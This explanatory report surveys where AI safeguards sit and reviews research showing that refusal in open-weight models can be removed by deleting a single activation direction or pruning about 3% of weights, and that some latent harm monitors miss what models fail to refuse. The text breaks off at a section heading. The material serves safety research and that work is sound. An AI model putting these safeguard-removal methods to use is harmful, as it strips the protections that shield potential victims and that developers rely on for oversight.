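# Are AI safeguards part of a model's weights or a layer added on top? What the evidence says about changing them

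## Where a safeguard can sit, and what a switch would be

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a passage one word or part of a word at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers use safeguards meant to stop a system from helping with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or from acting dangerously itself. Some safeguards are trained into the model, while others are separate programs, written instructions or legal terms. Where a safeguard sits strongly affects who can remove it, how long that takes, and what else changes with it.

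### What is inside a model

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. Activations are temporary numbers the model computes while processing a particular input.

The computation runs through a stack of layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for tracing and altering a model's internal workings, describe each layer as a pair of blocks. An attention block brings in information from elsewhere in the text, and a feed-forward block then transforms the result at each position separately. Both add their output to a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer. Leaving out some technical detail, the stream after layer $l$ is

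$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + a^{l} + f^{l}$$

where $x^{l}$ is the stream on entry to the layer, and $a^{l}$ and $f^{l}$ are what the attention and feed-forward blocks add to it.

The list is thousands of numbers long in a large model, so researchers can treat it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a line through that space. Researchers look for directions associated with a behaviour. For example, a refusal direction is a line along which the lists for requests a model refuses differ, on average, from the lists for requests it answers.

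### How a model learns to refuse

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text. It picks up facts, languages and skills, including dangerous ones if the text contains them. At this point, it may respond to a question by continuing with more questions. Post-training then turns it into an assistant.

*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, describes a common training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's outputs, and training adjusts the weights so that highly rated kinds of output become more likely. Refusal training can use the same method by scoring refusals of harmful requests above working instructions. With enough examples, the model also refuses harmful requests that were not in its training. In adversarial training, developers devise attacks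 on the model and train it to refuse those too. This has helped, but according to developers' own figures from 2025, an attacker with ten tries still succeeded about half the time.

The ratings in this procedure reward a way of responding and don't target the information stored in the model, so a model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still hold the explanation in its weights. Newer training has also moved away from outright refusals. With GPT-5, OpenAI adopted "safe-completions", which train the model to give as much help as it safely can, so a risky question may get a general answer where an older model would have refused.

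### One request, several places to stop it

Suppose that someone asks a commercial chatbot for working code to break into a hospital's patient records.

Users accept terms of use before they type anything. *Beyond Training* (2026), a catalogue of controls on models in use, counts more than ten categories of harm in Anthropic's policy alone. Terms give the company grounds to close an account, but they cannot block a message, and an attacker may not care about losing the account. Anthropic has backed up one of its terms with software for roughly this reason. The term forbids customers to use Claude to develop competing models, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 explains that classifiers now enforce it too, because otherwise the developers most willing to break the terms would gain.

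The message then goes to a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks what users send. When one of Anthropic's classifiers flags a request, the service can block it or pass it to a less capable model.

If the message gets through, the model receives it together with the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's words. A firm that sells billing software might tell its chatbot to discuss only billing. This instruction works only as far as the model follows it, but the firm can rewrite it without changing the weights. When Anthropic found that its new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had, it largely addressed this by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat service, and left the retraining for future models. A business that builds its own product on the same model writes its own system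 prompt, so it does not get that fix automatically.

When the model computes a response, it may decline, or it may have no useful answer because its developer kept the material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built open-weight models (models that anyone can download, run and modify) this way in *Deep Ignorance*. According to the news report *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic kept cybersecurity tasks out of the training of Claude Opus 5. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that data filtering works better against complex tasks, such as weapons development, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. Code is difficult to filter because the skill that makes a model a good programmer also helps an intruder. Filtering is probably the least dependable safeguard against the hospital request.

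Software can also step in while the model is computing. OpenAI serves two of its GPT-5.6 models with activation classifiers, which monitor the model's internal numbers for sensitive subjects and can intervene. Another classifier may check the finished text. After the conversation, the company can search its records for patterns of misuse. OpenAI's September 2026 list of its layers ranges from trained refusals, through system-level classifiers, to offline detection and "threat disruption".

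These stops can be hard to tell apart from the outside. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) sorted test prompts by outcome: blocked at the input, refused by the model, blocked at the output, or answered. A filter called Jev, placed in front of the model, blocked 517 of 520 harmful prompts at the input. Only three got through to the model, and two of those received an answer. A tester who counted only the unanswered prompts might have credited the model for refusals that were actually the filter's blocks. Jev also blocked 24 harmless prompts from a second set.

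### Three questions inside the word "intrinsic"

Writers often divide safeguards into intrinsic and external ones, but they disagree about which safeguards belong in each group. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) counts input and output classifiers as intrinsic, along with training on written principles, because both shape what the model is disposed to do. It defines external guardrails as those that limit what the model can do. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) places the same kind of classifier outside the model, as a "wrapper-level" filter that developers can easily update.

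The word combines three questions: whether the safeguard is in the weights, whether it is separable (meaning someone can change it without changing the model's other abilities), and who can change it. The answers vary independently.

| Safeguard | In the weights? | Separable from the model's abilities? | Who can change it on a hosted service | Who can change it once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
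| The model never learned the material | Yes, as a gap | No, the missing ability is the safeguard | The developer, by more training | Anyone able to teach the model the material |
| The model declines | Yes | Open to experiment | The developer, by more training | Anyone able to retrain the model |
| System prompt | No | Yes | Whoever builds the product | Whoever runs the copy |
| Classifier | No | Yes | Whoever runs the service or builds the product | Whoever runs the copy |
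| Terms of use | No | Yes | The developer, or developer and customer by contract | The developer, who cannot easily see breaches |

Location is usually the easiest of the three to settle, but some safeguards are hard to place. An activation classifier, for example, is a separate program that reads the model's internal activations. Another example is an early safeguard in Fable 5 against helping others build frontier AI. The newsletter Natural20 reported that it could change the prompt, lightly retrain the model or use steering, which means adding a direction to the activations. Anthropic soon replaced it with a safeguard that hands requests to another model.

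People also argue about which location is safer. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) presents the case for putting safeguards in the weights, which is that post-training can change a model's behaviour substantially, so that safe conduct comes from the model's own decision rules. But it objects that even a well-trained model will meet situations unlike its training, and when the model errs, nothing else stops the robot from acting on the error. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* points out a different weakness in filters, which sort text into fixed categories learned from a limited set of labelled examples and can miss subtle harms or harms in other languages. These weaknesses are a good reason for a company to use both, but a filter is less help to the developer of an open-weight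 model, because users can run the model without it.

A safeguard can be in the weights and still be separable, in the sense that the developer can produce the model with or without it. Anthropic tested the fully trained Claude Opus 5 and a "helpful-only" version, which developers make by leaving out the training to refuse, on tasks from harmful influence campaigns. The fully trained model refused. Anthropic used the helpful-only version to measure the underlying ability, which fell well short of running such a campaign autonomously. The two versions differ in their training, so the refusals are in the weights. But this example doesn't show that a developer could cut the refusals out of a finished model and leave the rest intact, which is harder than training a second version without them.

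Filtering a model's training data also shapes its weights, but removing this safeguard means teaching the model something new, so its abilities can't stay the same.

Outsiders cannot change a model's weights on a hosted service, but anyone can after a public release. Bengio and colleagues cite studies of "unlearning", training meant to suppress dangerous knowledge in open-weight models, in which further training on fewer than 100 examples undid the effect. Safeguards outside the weights can be much harder for outsiders to change. OpenAI lets security professionals and eligible biologists apply for "Trusted Access", but an ordinary user who reports a mistaken block does not immediately get account-level checks removed. Even guardrails of similar design can be controlled by different parties. *Beyond Training* records that Anthropic runs safety classifiers on its own servers, whereas the guardrails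 in OpenAI's toolkit for building agents follow rules that the application's builder writes.

### What would count as a switch

Talk of "switching off" a model's safety suggests a single part that someone could turn off. Zhang and colleagues distinguish locating the components that cause a behaviour from steering, their term for manipulating those components to change the output. A claim to have found a switch needs evidence of both. A true switch would meet four conditions.

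1. *It is in one place.* The safeguard is localised, meaning that it depends on a small, identifiable part of the model, rather than distributed over many parts. The claim has to specify a place in the activations or a place in the weights. Since every layer adds to the same stream, the amount of the stream that lies along a direction $r$ after $L$ layers is

   $$r\cdot x^{L} = r\cdot x^{0} + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} r\cdot\left(a^{l}+f^{l}\right)$$

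   and any layer can contribute to the sum. One direction could therefore govern refusal while the weights that produce it lie scattered through the whole model.

2. *Removing it stops the behaviour, and adding it produces the behaviour.* Ablation, which deletes a component or direction, tests the first half, and adding a direction tests the second. Either result alone is weak. Cutting a lamp's cable puts out the light, but the cable is not the switch, and a damaged model may stop refusing only because it has stopped writing sensible replies. Conversely, an added direction might force refusals by a route that the model never uses in ordinary operation.

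3. *It covers all the safeguards.* Experimenters favour refusal because they can count it, although even that goes wrong: in the Jev study, a keyword-based detector recorded a refusal when the model had given a harmless answer about pineapples joining political parties. Post-training also aims at truthfulness, at safe partial answers and at resistance to manipulation, and a part that controls refusal need not control any of these. Nor can a change to the weights remove a classifier that runs beside the model.

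4. *It leaves everything else unchanged.* This is separability in its strict form. The altered model should write, calculate and program as well as before, and behave the same way on matters unrelated to the safeguard. Tests can establish this only for the abilities that someone thought to measure.

By these standards, an external classifier comes fairly close to a literal switch. It is one program, and its operator can turn it off without changing the model's weights. Anthropic does this when it releases one model in two forms, Fable and Mythos, with different levels of safeguards, as described most recently in its *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1. The classifier fails on coverage, because turning it off does not remove the refusals that the model learned in post-training. Changing the classifier can also affect the service even though the weights stay the same. Anthropic's *Redeploying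 Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier, trained to close one gap, flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

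## Experiments on activations: does one direction control refusal?

The best-known evidence for a refusal switch inside a model comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. In every model they found one direction in the activations that seemed to control refusal. Deleting it made the model answer harmful requests that it normally refused, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Later work has mostly reproduced these effects. Researchers now disagree about how much of refusal the direction accounts for and what it represents.

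### Finding a direction and deleting it

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the activations for each list. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Averaging cancels out most of what distinguishes one request from another, such as its topic or length, and keeps what distinguishes the two lists. Dividing $r$ by its own length gives a direction of length one, $\hat r$. To delete this direction from an activation $x$, one subtracts the part of $x$ that lies along it:

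$$x' = x - (\hat r\cdot x)\,\hat r$$

Suppose an activation held two numbers instead of thousands. The harmful requests average (4, 5) and the harmless ones (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit direction is (0.6, 0.8). Now take a request with activation (2, 1). The amount along the unit direction is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Deleting the direction subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8), or (1.2, 1.6), and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along the unit direction.

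The same deletion moves both averages to (0.16, −0.12). Any later part of the model that relied on the gap between them can no longer distinguish a typical harmful request from a typical harmless one.

An individual request is another matter. Suppose the model also refuses when an activation is large along another direction, $s$ = (1, 0). The cosine of two directions measures how closely they line up: it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Here it is 0.6. Before the deletion, the request (2, 1) had an amount of 2 along $s$. Afterwards it has

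$$s\cdot x' = s\cdot x - (s\cdot\hat r)(\hat r\cdot x) = 2 - 0.6\times 2 = 0.8$$

So deleting the refusal direction weakens $s$ without removing it. If the remaining 0.8 is enough to trigger a refusal, the model still refuses. Most of the later work offers evidence on whether real models contain directions like $s$.

### What happened to the 13 models

Arditi and colleagues gave models 100 harmful requests, with and without the refusal direction deleted. The models refused nearly all of them when the direction was intact. In Meta's Llama-3 8B, deleting it cut the share of replies containing a stock refusal phrase from 95% to 1%. Anyone who has the weights can also make the deletion permanent by editing them.

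Stock phrases are a crude measure of refusal, so the researchers also had a classifier rate whether the replies were safe. It rated 97% of Llama-3 8B's normal replies safe, and 15% after the deletion. The 15% is higher than the 1% of replies that still contained stock refusal phrases because some replies neither refuse nor do harm. For example, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, an altered model offered to help and then explained that the Earth is round.

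Adding the direction caused refusals, even of harmless requests. Google's Gemma 7B normally lists the health benefits of yoga when asked. With the direction added, it declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

The original experiments treated refusal as a response to harmful requests, but models also decline for other reasons. A text-only model can't transcribe a recording, and no model can answer a question that leaves out necessary facts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In some, the model refused for safety or content reasons, such as when a request involved hate speech or help with crime. In others, it declined incomplete questions, unanswerable questions, tasks beyond its abilities, questions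 that treated it as a person, or harmless requests that it refused by mistake.

Each kind had its own direction. In Gemma, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, about the same as in the toy example. The directions for hate speech and help with crime were very similar, with a cosine of 0.92, while those for incomplete questions and mistaken refusals were almost at right angles. Sampling error doesn't explain the differences, because directions computed from different samples of the same kind had average cosines of about 0.96 or higher.

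Joad and colleagues steered the models along 11 different directions and found that the effects were mostly similar. They tested each direction on 100 prompts that called for refusal and 100 that did not. By design, the models refused half of each group before steering. In Gemma, steering along any of the 11 directions raised refusals to at least 92% in both groups. The researchers compare this to a single control knob.

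The comparison somewhat overstates how similar the directions are, because they all look alike once a model refuses almost everything. At a gentler setting in Llama, refusals in the first group rose from 44% to between 46% and 60%, depending on the direction. In Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, the direction for incomplete questions had almost no effect even at the strong setting. Still, most of the directions pushed the models the same way, even on prompts unrelated to the kind of refusal the directions came from.

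The directions did produce different wording. When the researchers steered Gemma along the direction for impossible tasks, every refusal cited a limit on its abilities. Along most of the safety directions, its refusals cited law, ethics or harm. This pattern was weaker in the other two models. For instance, the direction for questions that treat the model as a person most often led them to refuse on safety grounds.

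Deleting a direction showed a clearer difference between the kinds of refusal. After Joad and colleagues deleted a direction derived from safety refusals, refusals of crime and hate-speech requests fell to between zero and 11% across the three models. In most cases, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of prompts in the four non-safety categories. The figures for Gemma are the most informative because the researchers had selected prompts that Gemma refused before the change, then reused them for the other models. Gemma's refusal rate on the non-safety prompts fell from 100% to between 34% and 45%. This resembles the toy example, in which deleting one direction removed much, but not all, of what lay along neighbouring directions.

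Joad and colleagues also computed one direction from a mixture of all 11 kinds. Deleting it removed about 70% to 87% of refusals, depending on the model. They conclude that the different kinds of refusal share a large common component. They looked for this component with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into thousands of features, each active on only some inputs. For each kind of refusal, they listed the 1,000 features most associated with it. Nearly 900 features appeared on all 11 lists. That number probably overstates the overlap, because ten features were enough to steer the model, so lists this long must include many that matter little. But the result is consistent with the kinds of refusal sharing a core set of features and also having more specialised ones.

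### Several directions for the same refusals

Joad and colleagues varied the reason for refusing, but Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used only harmful requests. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, they asked whether more than one direction could control refusal of harmful requests. They had a computer search for directions instead of subtracting averages. Adding more of a direction should make refusal steadily more likely, and deleting it should stop refusals without changing the replies to harmless requests.

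They found whole regions of such directions, which they call cones. A cone consists of every mixture of a few basic directions in which no direction counts negatively:

$$\{\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N : \lambda_i \ge 0\}$$

With $N = 2$, this is a wedge on a flat page, and every arrow inside it affects refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the number of dimensions increased, more of the directions in the cones had little effect when deleted. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions than smaller ones did.

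A model with a cone of refusal directions may still have only one refusal mechanism, because all the directions might feed into it. Even directions at right angles to each other may not work independently. Deleting one leaves the amount along the other unchanged at the point of deletion, but later layers compute new values nonlinearly from what remains. When the researchers deleted one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other also faded in later layers.

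They therefore used a stricter test, which counts two directions as independent if deleting either one doesn't change how closely the activations align with the other in any layer. Several refusal directions passed, although each new one had a weaker effect than those before it. Deleting independent directions together had more effect than deleting one, as one would expect if they belonged to different mechanisms.

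There are two reasons for caution. First, a search through thousands of dimensions may find directions that change the output when someone alters them but play no part in the model's normal operation. Wollschläger and colleagues partly address this by showing that specially constructed text in the prompt could suppress one of the independent directions without any direct change to the activations. Second, all the searches aimed for the same sample replies, which the researchers had generated by deleting or adding the original refusal direction. They acknowledge that these shared targets may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be.

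Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, tested the more recent Qwen 3 family, whose models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Deleting one direction suppressed much of the refusal in the smaller models but largely failed in those with 8 billion and 14 billion weights, whichever method Winninger used to find the direction. Winninger attributes this to size, but size can't be the whole explanation, because Arditi and colleagues succeeded with models of 70 billion weights and more. The reasoning or the newer training might be responsible, but the experiment did not separate these causes. It also relied on other AI models to grade the replies, and Winninger names measurement as the study's main weakness.

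### Judging harm and declining to help

The direction comes from subtracting average activations over harmful and harmless requests, which differ both in whether the model refuses them and in whether they are harmful. Arditi and colleagues therefore warned that it might represent something like "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. If so, deleting it would leave a model that could no longer recognise harm.

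Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. They examined the activations at the end of the user's request and at the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting that tells the model to begin its reply. At the end of the request, the activations for harmful requests that the model went on to answer resembled those for other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, they resembled those for other requests that the model answers. The model seemed to represent harmfulness first and whether to refuse afterwards.

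Steering alone could not confirm this, because adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests. So the researchers attached a question to each request asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. When they steered a harmless request along the harmfulness direction, the reply changed from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left the reply at "No".

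A reader of the researchers' forum post on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* pointed out that answering "No" in this test is not a real refusal, which would be to decline the question. The researchers replied that the refusal direction mainly makes the model produce words of refusal, and that "No" can serve as one. If so, steering along that direction may push the model towards "No" regardless of its internal representation of harm. The test still shows that the two directions have different effects, but it is weaker evidence that the representation of harm stayed the same.

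Other results from Zhao and colleagues support the distinction. Some jailbreaks reduced the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal remained strong, and training a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on how it represented harm. Refusal directions were also fairly consistent across types of harm, while harmfulness directions varied more. This partly agrees with Joad and colleagues, who found that the refusal directions for hate speech and crime were similar in Gemma.

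*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) extended the question from harm to morality in general. In the main test, which used OLMo-3, deleting the refusal direction cut refusals from 25% to zero, while the model's score on moral judgements hardly changed. The experiment then swapped parts of the activations between requests in 42 matched pairs to see which parts affected the decision to refuse. Refusal depended on a single harm signal and little else in the model's moral representations. About three-quarters of what influenced the decision lay outside those representations.

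That causal result comes from one model, and others may work differently. In a smaller comparison, Llama's refusals appeared to draw on broader moral content, and the result for Qwen was unclear.

Findings also differ on when the direction forms. Arditi and colleagues reported that it is already present in models before post-training. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson compared the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests before post-training with the refusal direction afterwards and found a cosine similarity of only 0.155. Both findings can be true, because a pretrained model may show some activity along the later refusal direction even if it separates harmful from harmless requests mostly along a different one. In OLMo-3, at least, most of the refusal direction seems to have formed during post-training.

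If a model still recognizes harm after its refusal is removed, a developer could use that recognition as a safeguard. Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard that reads the harmfulness signal directly. Latent Guard was right on 75% of the harmful prompts that used persuasion to get past the model Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated classifier.

Later results are less encouraging. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) followed the same method and found that the harm and refusal readings rose and fell together. Both were high for requests the model refused and much lower for harmful requests it answered. A detector of this kind would therefore be weakest on the harmful requests that the model fails to refuse, where it is most needed. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reaches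 a similar conclusion when comparing the monitor and the model at equal false-alarm rates. It also cites a 2026 study by Llorente-Saguer in which a harm direction survived the removal of refusal but changed with the method of measuring it. So the harm signal is probably distinct from refusal, but it may not be dependable enough to replace it.

### Why a system prompt restored refusals in Llama-2

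Arditi and colleagues found a further complication when they measured how often altered models complied with 159 harmful requests, with and without the models' standard system prompts.

| Altered model | Complied, no system prompt | Complied, standard system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 79.9% | 22.6% |
| Llama-2 13B | 61.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama-2 70B | 62.9% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 7B | 74.8% | 79.2% |
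| Qwen 14B | 74.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen 72B | 79.2% | 78.0% |

The wording of the prompts alone doesn't seem to explain the difference between the Llama-2 and Qwen results. Llama-2's standard prompt includes lengthy instructions to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. But when the researchers gave Llama-2's prompt to two of the altered Qwen models, compliance fell only slightly, from 79.2% to 75.5% in the 7B model and from 84.3% to 78.0% in the 14B model.

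Arditi and colleagues then tried 12 system prompts on the 7B model from each family. Llama-2's compliance averaged 30% and varied widely from prompt to prompt, while Qwen's averaged 77% and varied little. The most likely explanation is that Llama-2 responds more strongly to system prompts in general. The researchers don't explain why, but one possible cause is a difference in how the two developers trained their models to follow instructions.

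The result also bears on the claim that a single direction controls refusal. The altered Llama-2 models could not represent that direction at all, yet they still withheld most of the harmful content when instructed to be safe. They must have used another mechanism, perhaps the one they use to follow any other instruction.

### Training against the weakness

If refusal depends too much on one direction, a developer might try to train a model so that refusal depends on several. Training on varied examples of refusal, or on refusals that explain their reasons in full, might connect the behaviour to more of what the model has learned. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it.

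*HARC* (2026) builds on the finding that harm and refusal have separate directions. Jailbreaks suppress these directions before the model starts to reply. The paper uses fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) to link the two, both while the model reads the prompt and while it writes the response. The aim is to make the model refuse when it detects harm, and the training improved safety without a loss of general ability. This should help against jailbreaks, but it isn't the same as spreading refusal over more directions. A tighter link could even make deleting a single direction more damaging, if that removed both signals at once.

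Joad and colleagues discuss a study by Kim and Kim (2026) in which training a model on the reasons for refusing, instead of on stock phrases, reduced mistaken refusals and kept the model safe. This benefit of fuller refusal training is separate from resistance to deletion. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether a refusal mechanism that drew on more of a model's moral knowledge would be harder to remove. The Qwen 3 results show that a single deletion can fail against a modern model, but they don't show which part of the training made the difference.

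### How close it comes to a switch

Of the four conditions for a switch, the refusal direction best meets the second, which is that removing it stops the behaviour and adding it produces the behaviour. Both effects appeared in all 13 of the original models. Arditi and colleagues also have some evidence suggesting that the direction is used in ordinary operation, rather than only forcing refusals by an otherwise unused route when it is added. In the smallest Qwen model, they studied a string of nonsense text that acts as a jailbreak when it follows a harmful request. The string reduced activity along the refusal direction to about the level for harmless requests, while random text of the same length did not. This test covered only one model and one string.

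The first condition, that the safeguard is in one place, is largely met in the activations of many chat models from 2023 and 2024, where one direction captures most of refusal. The same isn't true of the weights. When the researchers traced the refusal signal in the same small Qwen model to its sources, they examined the eight attention components that contributed most, so even there no single component produced it. Finding safety-critical weights requires a different kind of experiment.

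The direction does not cover all the safeguards. After it is deleted, models still refuse many requests for reasons other than safety, and a cautious system prompt still affects Llama-2.

The altered models met the last condition, that everything else stays the same, surprisingly well but not perfectly. On standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, they scored on average less than one percentage point below the originals. There were exceptions, such as Qwen 7B, which lost 6.3 points on a test of school mathematics. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, all 13 models did worse, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. When asked why the government lies about alien spacecraft, the original Llama-3 8B corrected the premise, but the altered version went along with it.

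Some of that damage came from how the direction was chosen. Wollschläger and colleagues selected directions more carefully and reduced the drop in TruthfulQA scores by 40% on average. The rest may be unavoidable if declining to endorse a conspiracy theory is partly the same behaviour as declining a harmful request.

The effects also depend on the type of intervention. Deleting the direction hardly affected how well the models predicted ordinary text, but subtracting a fixed amount of it usually made predictions noticeably worse, because this pushed the activations for harmless requests well outside the model's normal range. Strong steering has the same problem. When Winninger steered Qwen 3 8B along a less important direction, the model refused a few harmless requests and then quickly began to produce nonsense. Refusals that appear only when a model is close to producing nonsense are little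 evidence of how it normally decides what to refuse.

### From open models to closed ones

All these experiments need access to a model's activations, which users of a hosted service don't have. The results therefore provide little evidence about what an outsider can do to a closed model, though they may help explain how such a model works.

In the original experiments, a single direction could control refusal in all 13 models, which came from four developers and whose safety training followed two different approaches. This is the best argument that the leading companies' models from the same period work similarly, since it would be odd if they were entirely different.

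But Arditi and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to proprietary or later models, and the Qwen 3 results support the caution about later models. The closest evidence on a leading company's models comes from Reblitz-Richardson's tests of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Its refusals depended on a harm signal, as OLMo-3's did, but its written reasoning could also change whether it refused. In a model like this, a measurement taken just before the reply begins may miss part of the decision. A refusal direction may also be harder to compute for models trained to give safe partial answers, because there may be no clear line between refused and answered requests. Companies could run these tests on their own models and publish the results. Until they do, the results from open models make it reasonable to guess that closed models have refusal directions too,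 but we can't estimate how much those directions control.

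## Experiments on weights: a small region or the whole model?

Deleting the refusal direction from the activations doesn't reveal which weights produce it, so researchers have searched the weights as well. Two of the main studies have results that seem to conflict but can both be true, because the experiments tested different things. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, removed about 3% of the weights from Llama-2 chat models. The models lost their safety training but stayed useful. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, searched five Llama and Qwen models for a set of directions specific to safety and found none.

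### Removing 3% of the weights

Wei and colleagues estimated how much each weight mattered when the model refused harmful requests, and separately how much it mattered when the model answered ordinary ones. They looked for weights that ranked high for refusal but not for ordinary answers:

$$S = S_{\text{safety}} \setminus S_{\text{utility}}$$

Here $S_{\text{safety}}$ is the set of weights most important for refusing, and the backslash leaves out any that are also in the set most important for ordinary answers. The researchers separated ranks in a similar way. Ranks are simple patterns that add up to a full table of weights, and each table in the smaller model, Llama-2 7B, has 4,096 of them.

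The researchers measured safety by counting how many of 100 harmful requests got a reply without a stock refusal phrase. They measured usefulness by averaging the model's accuracy on six multiple-choice tests of reading, reasoning and common knowledge. Llama-2 7B originally answered none of the harmful requests and scored 58% on the tests. With fewer than 3% of its weights removed, it answered nearly all the requests and still scored above 50%. Removing fewer than 100 ranks, or about 2.5%, had a similar effect. In one such case, the model answered 71% of the harmful requests and still scored 58% on the tests.

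Guessing would score about 37% on the six tests, because three offer two choices and three offer four. A fall from 58% to 50% would therefore remove more than a third of the model's margin over guessing. The result for ranks is better evidence than the 50% figure that a model can lose its safety while keeping its other abilities, although none of the tests requires the model to write anything.

In control experiments, Wei and colleagues removed the weights most important for refusing without first setting aside those needed for ordinary answers. Accuracy fell to about 35%, which meant the model was guessing. Removing only the most important rank lowered it to 38%. So the weights that matter most for safety also matter for nearly everything else, and the 3% is what remains after subtracting the overlap.

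Removing 10% of the weights at random pushed accuracy below 50% and weakened safety. Removing the weights rated least important for refusing did little harm to accuracy and slightly improved safety, which suggests that the importance ratings reflected real differences between weights.

In another comparison, more than half of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the units that make up its attention blocks, each carried enough information for a simple detector to tell harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. Yet removing the heads that best distinguished the two damaged safety less than removing the selected weights did, when both removals lowered the model's accuracy by the same amount. Information about harm is available throughout the model, even though refusal depends heavily on a few of its weights.

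"Region" is a slightly misleading word for those weights, because they are sparse but spread out. Three per cent of a 7-billion-weight model is about 200 million weights, and the researchers looked for candidates throughout the model by ranking the weights within each row of each table.

### Searching for a safety subspace

Ponkshe and colleagues studied the changes that training makes to a model. Subtracting the weights before training from the weights after it gives an update:

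$$\Delta = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}$$

For each model, the researchers computed the weight update from ordinary post-training and the update from training on safe responses alone. The main directions of such an update and all their combinations form a subspace, much as two directions on a table top define the whole surface. If safety has its own subspace, these updates are an obvious place to look for it.

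The researchers then trained the models further, either on 20,000 mathematics problems or on 4,000 harmful examples. For each new update, they calculated the share that fell inside the candidate subspace:

$$E = \frac{\lVert P\Delta\rVert^2}{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}$$

$P$ keeps the part of the update inside the subspace and discards the rest. If the subspace were specific to safety, the update from harmful training should have had a larger share inside it than the update from mathematics training. The shares were about the same. They were also the same for two kinds of control, subspaces built from a random selection of the update's directions and subspaces unrelated to the update.

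The main directions did differ from random ones in their effects. Changes along them altered behaviour more, whether the model was learning mathematics or learning to be harmful. One experiment mixed the two, with harmful examples making up a fifth of the data. An AI judge scored harmfulness from 1 to 5. These are the results for the Qwen model with 3 billion weights:

| Part of the new training kept | Mathematics problems solved | Harmfulness score |
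|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 1.47 |
| Random half of the directions | 64% | 1.57 |
| Main half of the directions | 65% | 1.69 |
| All | 73% | 1.99 |

The researchers also tried the reverse, discarding changes along the main directions to try to filter out the harm. Compared with discarding random directions, this reduced harmfulness no faster and lowered mathematics scores faster. A developer who used this filter would lose useful learning as well as harmful learning.

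The differences in the table are small. The harmful examples raised this model's score by only half a point, so a selective effect would be hard to detect. The stronger evidence is that the same pattern appears in all five models, including a small Llama model whose score rose from 2.80 to 4.07 after training on only harmful examples.

A further test compared the directions in which different kinds of training changed the weights. Harmful training overlapped most with mathematics training, more than with the post-training it undoes. In models that had received only safety training, the safety update also overlapped most with mathematics. All of these overlaps were greater than chance, which led Ponkshe and colleagues to describe a general "learning subspace" that many kinds of training use.

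They found no safety subspace in the activations either. This counts against a large region reserved for safety, but it can't rule out a single refusal direction, because their measure compares only the directions along which activations vary most. Harmful and harmless prompts can share those directions and still have different averages along a direction where activations vary less, and Arditi and colleagues defined the refusal direction as a difference in averages.

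### Necessary, localised and separable

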